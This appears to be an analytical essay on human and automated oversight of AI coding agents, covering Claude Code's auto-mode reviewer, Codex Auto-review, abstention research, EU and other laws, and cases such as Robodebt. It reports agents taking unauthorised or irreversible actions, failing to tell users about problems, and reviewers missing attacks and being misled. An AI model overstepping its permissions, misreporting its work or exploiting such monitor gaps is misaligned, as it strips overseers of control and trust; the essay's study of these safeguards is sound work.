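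Auto mode ignores user-written rules that allow every shell command or any Python program, because the commands that could do the most damage would then never reach the reviewer. A user with such a rule therefore gets more review in auto mode than in Manual mode.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If the first answer is to block, the reviewer checks the same action again, reasoning step by step, and can reverse that decision.

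Anthropic's software reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic worried that a persuasive agent could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. In its tests, adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, meaning those the user hadn't authorised. A reviewer that saw only the agent's actions had the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

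When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running from a script, with no way to ask a person, Claude Code ends the run instead.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
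|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Cases tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are overeager. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions, and both stages together would block about 40, but roughly one more overeager action would get through with both. If each false alarm wastes a minute, the second stage is worth having as long as an overeager action does less than about 13 hours' worth of damage on average.

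False alarms also count towards the limit of twenty blocks. An agent that takes 80 actions an hour would reach the limit in about three hours with the first stage alone, and in more than sixty with both stages. With only the first stage, a developer who left an agent running overnight would often find it waiting for approval in the morning.

For some actions, the possible damage far outweighs 13 hours of work. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. The user has to leave auto mode or run such a command personally.

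The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later. The test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, so it can't show whether the reviewer overlooks the same things people do.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

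Anthropic considers 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully approves every action. The paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that few people are that careful.

### What the August results add

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting simulated attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reported in August that the reviewer missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.

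That average includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making its changes. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. This suggests a real improvement, but the miss rates of 17% in March and 7% in August can't be compared directly, because the March test used real overeager actions and Apollo's used artificial attacks.

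Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manually approved ones, but both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 6 in every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in each mode, and the systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 250 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions but only 95 of every 10,000 manual ones, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3% even though the two modes are equally safe.

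Users also choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that they personally review high-stakes production changes. Users who follow that advice, like the cloud engineer at Gusto, move the sessions most likely to damage production into the manual group.

The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because sessions in auto mode may run longer and attempt more, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm. Randomly assigning users to a mode would keep them from choosing manual approval for their riskiest work, and counting harm per action instead of per session would adjust for the longer sessions. Until somebody does both, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode is safer, though it gives no sign that auto mode is much worse.

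Anthropic's figures also don't cover every kind of work equally well. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate. Willison points out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

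### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI built its automated reviewer around a sandbox, a restricted environment for its agent, Codex. By default, Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands in the sandbox, but it can't reach the network. Actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review. To do anything outside it, the agent has to ask, and a second Codex agent answers in place of the user. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, stresses that this changes who reviews the requests but gives the agent no new permissions.

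Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of them in the sandbox and requested approval for 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. An agent that takes 80 actions an hour would therefore ask a person something about every 42 hours, instead of about every ten minutes if a person handled every approval request.

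The approval rate can't show whether the seven denials were right. OpenAI measured it on requests that users had already approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% were false alarms if the users had read those requests carefully, but some of those denials may have prevented harm if the users had approved them without reading.

OpenAI therefore tested safety on artificial cases, in which the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions. It also stopped 99.3% of attempts to make the agent run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure drops to 90.2% if the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional misses weren't serious. They caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and that testers have misled it.

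Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products by measuring how often an agent obeyed harmful instructions hidden in the content it read. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review.

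OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It sees the agent's visible messages and tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts itself. That should help when the danger depends on a file's contents, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's account of what it is doing. Anthropic found that its reviewer did better without this extra information, but that finding may not apply to a reviewer that can check the facts.

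Codex also stops an agent after the reviewer denies three requests in a row or ten of the last 50. A user can override one denial for one retry, but the reviewer may refuse again if the policy doesn't allow an override.

### Agents that ask for themselves

An automated reviewer can only judge what an agent proposes. If the agent has misunderstood the job, asking a question at the start is better than having its work blocked an hour later.

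Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That could mean the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some degree. But complex tasks also involve more decisions, so the agent could ask twice as many questions overall and still ask fewer per decision. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

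Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to seek approval for an action in 11%. These questions help the user get the right result, but they are a poor substitute for a safety check.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes clarification, in which the agent asks for information and stays in control, from deferral, in which it hands the decision to someone else. Deferral is most useful before the agent has committed to anything, because side effects can accumulate afterwards. An agent also shouldn't automatically defer the decisions it is least sure about, since the person may be no better at making them.

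### How sure is sure enough?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models choose between acting and escalating. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each case came with a hint about how reliable a prediction would be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

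The table shows the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to do either. The last column shows what an error would have to cost for that to be the right point to switch, according to the threshold formula.

| Model | Accuracy at which it stops mostly escalating | Cost of an error that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | About 2 checks |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | About 2 checks |
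| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | About 5 checks |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | About 7 checks |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | About 11 checks |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | About 12 checks |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The two models in the last row would escalate more than half of their decisions even if they were certain to be right. None of the thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models what an error would cost. But a deployer who replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts on much weaker evidence. If a check costs $2 and an error costs $500, the right threshold is 99.6%, so the first six models would act far too readily.

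DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and used each model's choices to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. A model's average estimate can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment.

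Telling a model how much worse an error is than an escalation helped if the model also had room to reason. When the prompt stated that an error was four times as bad, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 63.9% of the time, barely more than the 62.0% without that information. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. After training on worked examples of the calculation that weighs errors against escalations, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice between 98% and 100% of the time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training examples.

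The training taught the model to do the calculation, but not to judge its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. Deployed agents seldom get such a hint, but a deployer with audit results could supply one by telling the agent how often it has been right on each kind of task.

### Newer models stop when they can see the problem

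These eight models are now old, and predicting a yes-or-no decision is much simpler than an agent's usual work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one respect, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, so that the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right.

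The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. Some also reported problems too late. For example, an agent told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one cancelled first, then reported that it couldn't find a suitable seat.

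Models from late 2026 do much better on at least one kind of problem. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. In some runs two reservations matched, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The researchers varied what the search revealed and recorded how often agents took the irreversible action anyway. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

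| What the search revealed | 36 earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the count showed a second reservation, the newest models always looked it up and then never cancelled either one. When a second reservation existed but nothing indicated it, they acted almost as often as when there was only one. If the agent gets the same information in both situations, more caution can't make it ask only when there is a second reservation. It can only ask every time or risk acting on the wrong reservation every time.

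The deployer can fix the search tool, though. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a customer service test. When the search returned the added customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A search that also required the customer's street let agents complete nearly as many tasks as when there was only one such customer.

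Another result is a problem for policies that let agents take reversible actions as long as they report them. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo the action, 12 acted despite the count of two. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A log that the agent doesn't write itself would be a safer way to keep the user informed.

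### Who reviews the reviewer?

The case for automated reviewers depends largely on how badly people do the same job. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports remarks from June 2026 by Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security. He said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Software doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. It is also cheap, needing only a small amount of extra computation per action. (Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell agents, of course, and agents are easier to sell if customers don't have to watch them.)

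One objection is that a software reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic used a Claude model to review Claude, and OpenAI used a GPT model to review Codex. The misses in Anthropic's March test suggest that this does happen. In most of the misses examined, the reviewer read too much into what the user said, as an overeager agent does. A faulty software reviewer can also repeat its mistake for every customer at once, while tired people miss different things. But the vendor can correct it for everyone with one update, as Anthropic did after Apollo's tests.

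Fixed rules don't share the agent's misunderstandings. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends starting with controls outside the agent that limit which tools it can use and what data it can reach. A person would make the final decision on high-consequence actions, such as financial transactions. For each kind of operation, the deployer would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, and reduce review only if the record stays good. The outcomes matter most, because frequent agreement between the agent and the person may only mean that the person approves everything.

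An automated reviewer also changes which actions are worth having a person check. Suppose an agent is wrong 1% of the time, and a careful human check costs $4 and catches 95% of errors. Without other safeguards, the check pays for itself if an error costs more than about $420. If an automated reviewer that misses 17% of errors screens the actions first, only 0.17% of actions are errors that get past it, and the human check pays for itself only if an error costs more than about $2,500. If the person tends to miss the same errors as the software and catches only half of those that remain, the threshold rises to about $4,700. With an automated reviewer this accurate, human review would be a waste of money for most small refunds, but not for a change that could take down a production database.

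The other objection is that nobody is accountable for the software's approvals. A person who approves a harmful action may have to explain it and could lose their job, and Brandwine acknowledges that agents don't fear those consequences. But a person who approves by reflex doesn't add much accountability either. AWS warns that too many requests shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail", and The Next Web quotes IBM calling this kind of human review "liability laundering".

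Amazon holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved the particular action, such as writing and running a script that causes an outage. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it was acting for. That responsibility is reasonable for an engineer who chose the agent's permissions, but harder to justify for a developer who has an automated reviewer only because the vendor changed the default.

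## What human review does the law require?

No law described here sets a review rate for AI agents in general. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a medical treatment, so their rules mostly don't apply to the coding agent from the bug fix. But if the same online shop used an agent to rank 300 applicants for warehouse jobs and reject 250 of them, that agent would fall under two European laws, the AI Act and the GDPR.

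### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to supply it in a form that lets the overseer do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

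- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

All five are abilities, and a recruiter could have them all without opening any of the 250 rejected applications. In Baum and Laux's terms, the list describes a switch, because nothing in it requires the agent to wait. Oversight must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a regulator could still object that nobody reviewed the rejected applications. But the article gives no figure for how much review is enough.

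For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also follow the provider's instructions, but is otherwise free to organise its own staff. A specific review rate is therefore most likely to come from the provider. If the hiring agent's instructions require a recruiter to read every rejected application, an employer that skips this breaches Article 26. Larger companies risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

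*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides whether a recruiter gets ten seconds or ten minutes per application. Awareness also looks like a weak remedy, since Mackworth found that urging his observers to pay attention did not improve their accuracy.

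### When an agent counts as high-risk

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, which include recruitment, individual credit scoring and public benefits. A system with a listed use is exempt from this classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for somebody else's assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

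Adding a human reviewer doesn't change whether a system counts as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Otherwise, an employer could avoid the duty of effective oversight by promising some oversight. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so the shop couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by having one agent summarise applications, another score them and a third send the rejections.

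General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a vendor presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. If the vendor consistently excludes hiring, a shop that still uses the agent to hire may take on the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. The guidelines are a draft from May 2026 and won't be binding even when final, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

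None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk because of | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| A listed use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| A regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

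Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a vendor replaces an agent's model every few months, the agent's exemption will largely depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers ordinary agents. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

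### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018, so the shop needs to consider its recruiter before 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

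There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. So the GDPR sometimes requires human review before the decision and sometimes only afterwards, on request.

European data protection authorities say in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" once for 250 rejections doesn't meet this standard.

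The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in 2023. Uber had cut off drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that this review was not much more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to cases where the human and the software belong to different companies. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan and the bank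 didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

It is unclear how strong "strongly" has to be. In the SCHUFA case, the German court reported that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. But a high agreement rate is ambiguous in court, as it is in Claude Code. Records of how long reviewers took and which planted errors they stopped would be better evidence.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, separately from the AI Act changes. The new wording would let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision.

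### Britain moves the check to afterwards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now "solely automated" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The larger change lets companies make most significant decisions without a person. Strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, the company must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

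A British version of the shop could therefore let its agent reject all 250 applicants on its own, provided it respected these rights and other laws, such as those against discrimination. If 5 applicants asked for a person to review their rejection, the review rate would be 2%. Reviewing only on request saves recruiters a lot of time, but it misses mistakes that applicants don't notice, and most rejected applicants have no way to know whether the agent made one.

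### Advice in Singapore, a prohibition in California

Singapore's government published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the European laws, it is voluntary and was written for agents. It advises deployers to first limit what an agent can access, then choose checkpoints that require human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment. It also warns about automation bias and recommends regular audits of whether the human oversight works.

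That is close to the best practice the evidence supports, and it would cover the coding agent's deployment as well as the hiring agent's rejections. But a deployer can ignore the advice without breaking the law. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, but notes that the practices and evidence behind the principles vary considerably in maturity.

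California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law followed public anger over insurers' use of algorithms to refuse claims. It covers health plans and insurers that California regulates, which leaves out many large employers' self-funded plans.

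In effect, a human must review every medical denial, but an insurer may still automate approvals. This difference makes economic sense because the insurer pays for a scan that its software wrongly approves, and so has good reason to fix the software, while the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal.

California's law, however, sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A doctor who signs whatever the software recommends would violate the duty to consider the patient's circumstances, but an outsider would struggle to prove it. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 addresses this more directly. An insurer's medical director must individually review each denial on medical grounds, using independent medical judgment, and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

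### Can people do what these rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Some ban solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't. Newer experiments with agents mostly support his conclusion.

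His second objection is that the rules can do harm. Suppose a welfare agency wants software that is too unreliable to decide claims alone. It might have to give up the idea if there were no oversight rule, but the rule lets it add an official who signs each decision, which makes the software look safe enough to buy. If the official catches few errors, the agency has adopted a bad system because of a rule that protects almost nobody. The vendor and the agency's managers can then blame the official for what goes wrong.

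Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it.

To test human review of an AI agent, the agency could plant errors in past cases and publish how many its own staff stopped under a normal workload. It would have to repeat the test periodically, because reviewers may do worse in their sixth month than in a two-week trial. A private company has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, although a regulator or large customer could demand the same test.

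The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", which a regulator could read as a demand for evidence that the oversight works. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks describe what overseers must do and contain little about whether they realistically can. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and a requirement to measure catch rates would fit well in them.

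### A name on the decision

Defenders of these rules can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A named reviewer can be asked for reasons, can reverse the decision, and can lose a licence or a job. Someone refused a benefit can then argue with a person. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice strengthened the applicant's position by holding that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

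Appeals can also find errors that routine review misses. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 applications for a benefit, 50 of them wrongly. An official who reviews them all and catches 14% of the errors corrects 7. If a fifth of the other 43 wrongly refused people appeal, and four in five of those appeals succeed, another 7 errors are corrected. If 5% of the 950 people who were rightly refused also appeal, the appeal officers read about 57 files to correct as many errors as the first official found in 1,000. Their job is easier because about 15% of the appeals concern a real error, compared with 5% of the original refusals, and because applicants point out what the agent got wrong.

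But 36 people remain wrongly refused, most of them because they never appealed. People who are ill, busy or unfamiliar with the system are probably overrepresented among them. An appeal also comes too late for an irreversible action, such as an eviction.

I think the reply shows that somebody should be answerable for each consequential decision and able to reverse it. It doesn't show that this person should approve every action in advance. Holding a reviewer responsible for 250 decisions they had no time to read is also unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Accountability works better if whoever set the workload is held responsible and the reviewer answers for cases they had a real chance to judge.

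### The British call for human control

On 30 November 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which he reportedly thinks could come soon (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

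An agreement like this could establish that nobody should run an AI system that people can't stop or redirect. It could also produce better evidence on oversight if countries had to report incidents in which a person approved the harmful action.

The compact would settle very little about everyday approvals. A developer who leaves a coding agent in auto mode retains control in the sense that they can halt it at any moment, even if it takes 80 actions an hour that no person sees. So does a developer who approves all 80 without reading them. The compact would have to define control in terms of particular actions to establish which of these arrangements is acceptable, or whether a refund may go ahead while an email to 212 customers must wait. Countries that agree on the principle could still disagree about how to treat each action.

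## What happened where human review was cut to save money?

The best-documented cases are older than AI agents. Each program in them did one narrow job, usually by applying fixed rules or making a statistical prediction. The cases are still useful because commissions, auditors and accident investigators examined them and published the kind of findings that companies rarely publish about themselves.

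### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia pays many welfare benefits every fortnight and reduces them when the recipient earns money. To find overpayments, the Department of Human Services compared people's reported income with their tax records. Compliance officers were responsible for investigating possible overpayments, checking for discrepancies and contacting the people involved (AIhub, 2023).

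From 2016, an online system took over most of this work. It divided a person's annual income evenly across the year, a method called income averaging, and calculated a debt from the result. Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half. The year's income of A$15,600 averages A$600 a fortnight, so the system counts A$600 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when the student earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$250 a fortnight. The student gets a demand for A$3,250 despite having reported everything correctly.

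An officer who looked at the student's payslips would have seen the mistake immediately. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. Information Age reports that staff had previously taken a year to do that many.

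Robodebt was meant to save money. According to the news agency AAP, the commission's report put the planned savings at A$4.7 billion. The scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* also lists a A$1.2 billion settlement and A$112 million in compensation. These figures overlap, and much of the settlement was money that the government returned or stopped demanding.

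The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. If an officer had spent two hours checking each case, at an assumed A$100 an hour, this would have cost about A$76 million. The department would also have had to check people who really owed money, so the full cost would have been higher. But when a budget counts recovered debts as savings, it includes wrong debts until they are refunded, so there is little reason to pay for such checks.

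The Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, and the commission found that the proposal later put to Cabinet was misleading. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the scheme continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Commissioner Catherine Holmes described public servants obliging ministers "on a quest for savings", and found that neither the ombudsman nor the appeals tribunal hindered the scheme.

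Two of the commission's recommendations suggest why appeals had so little effect. One was for the agency to identify tribunal cases that raised significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials. The other was for the tribunal's successor to publish important first-instance decisions. Without these steps, the department could lose an appeal and continue averaging other people's incomes.

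Later versions of the scheme involved staff more, according to BTW Media. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and in 2020 it reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. Extra staff alone would not have been enough, because an official who repeated the calculation would have got the same wrong debt. The original check was valuable because officers could look for evidence that the tax records didn't contain.

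### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to decide whether people who had received benefits had committed fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, the system's designers meant it to run without human oversight. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused at least 20,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015. Some of them received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

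Three official checks produced three error rates:

| Findings checked | When published | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that people had appealed | February 2016 | 92% |
| Findings the computer had made alone | December 2016 | 93% |
| Reviewed cases from a further group of about 28,000 | May 2017 | 47.5% |

The state's own review of the computer's decisions, reported by Michigan Public (2016), produced almost the same figure as the first one. The first figure alone could have been misleading, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. The last figure, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers only the cases reviewed by that point in the year.

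An error rate of 93% is easy to detect. In a random sample of five findings, the chance of seeing no error is 0.07^5, or about one in 600,000. One official could have found the problem in the first week by checking the evidence behind each finding.

Appeals could have revealed it too, but the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusations. Many therefore couldn't appeal in time, which also deprived the agency of information about its own mistakes.

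The cost motive is less clear than in Australia. The design without human oversight is documented, but the savings the agency expected from it are not. As with Robodebt, a false accusation could bring in money, because fraud penalties went into the agency's contingent fund. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for an audit of that fund.

In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17 (2016). The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017, and the agency spent much of that year reviewing old cases. It therefore still did much of the checking, but after people had already paid. The state also paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action and, after the 2017 review, chose Deloitte for a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

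### One operator in the car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the crash and Uber's supervision of its operators.

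The remaining operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, according to Transport Topics. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. Uber had turned off the car's automatic braking, so only the operator could have stopped it. According to the safety magazine ISHN, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also found that Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and that removing the second operator weakened oversight further.

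If two operators each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both look away at once only a ninth of the time. The benefit of a second operator would be smaller if each relied on the other to watch the road. Still, the remaining operator's attention had become much more important, and Uber was hardly measuring it.

Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but in one a safety driver had to take control to avoid a head-on collision, so Uber knew that its software sometimes needed a person to intervene.

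Uber may have removed the second operator to save money, but this is only an inference from the fact that one operator costs less than two. The NTSB criticised the effect of the decision rather than its motive. Uber later introduced a safety management system and went back to two operators when it resumed road tests.

### Health insurers and the missing error rate

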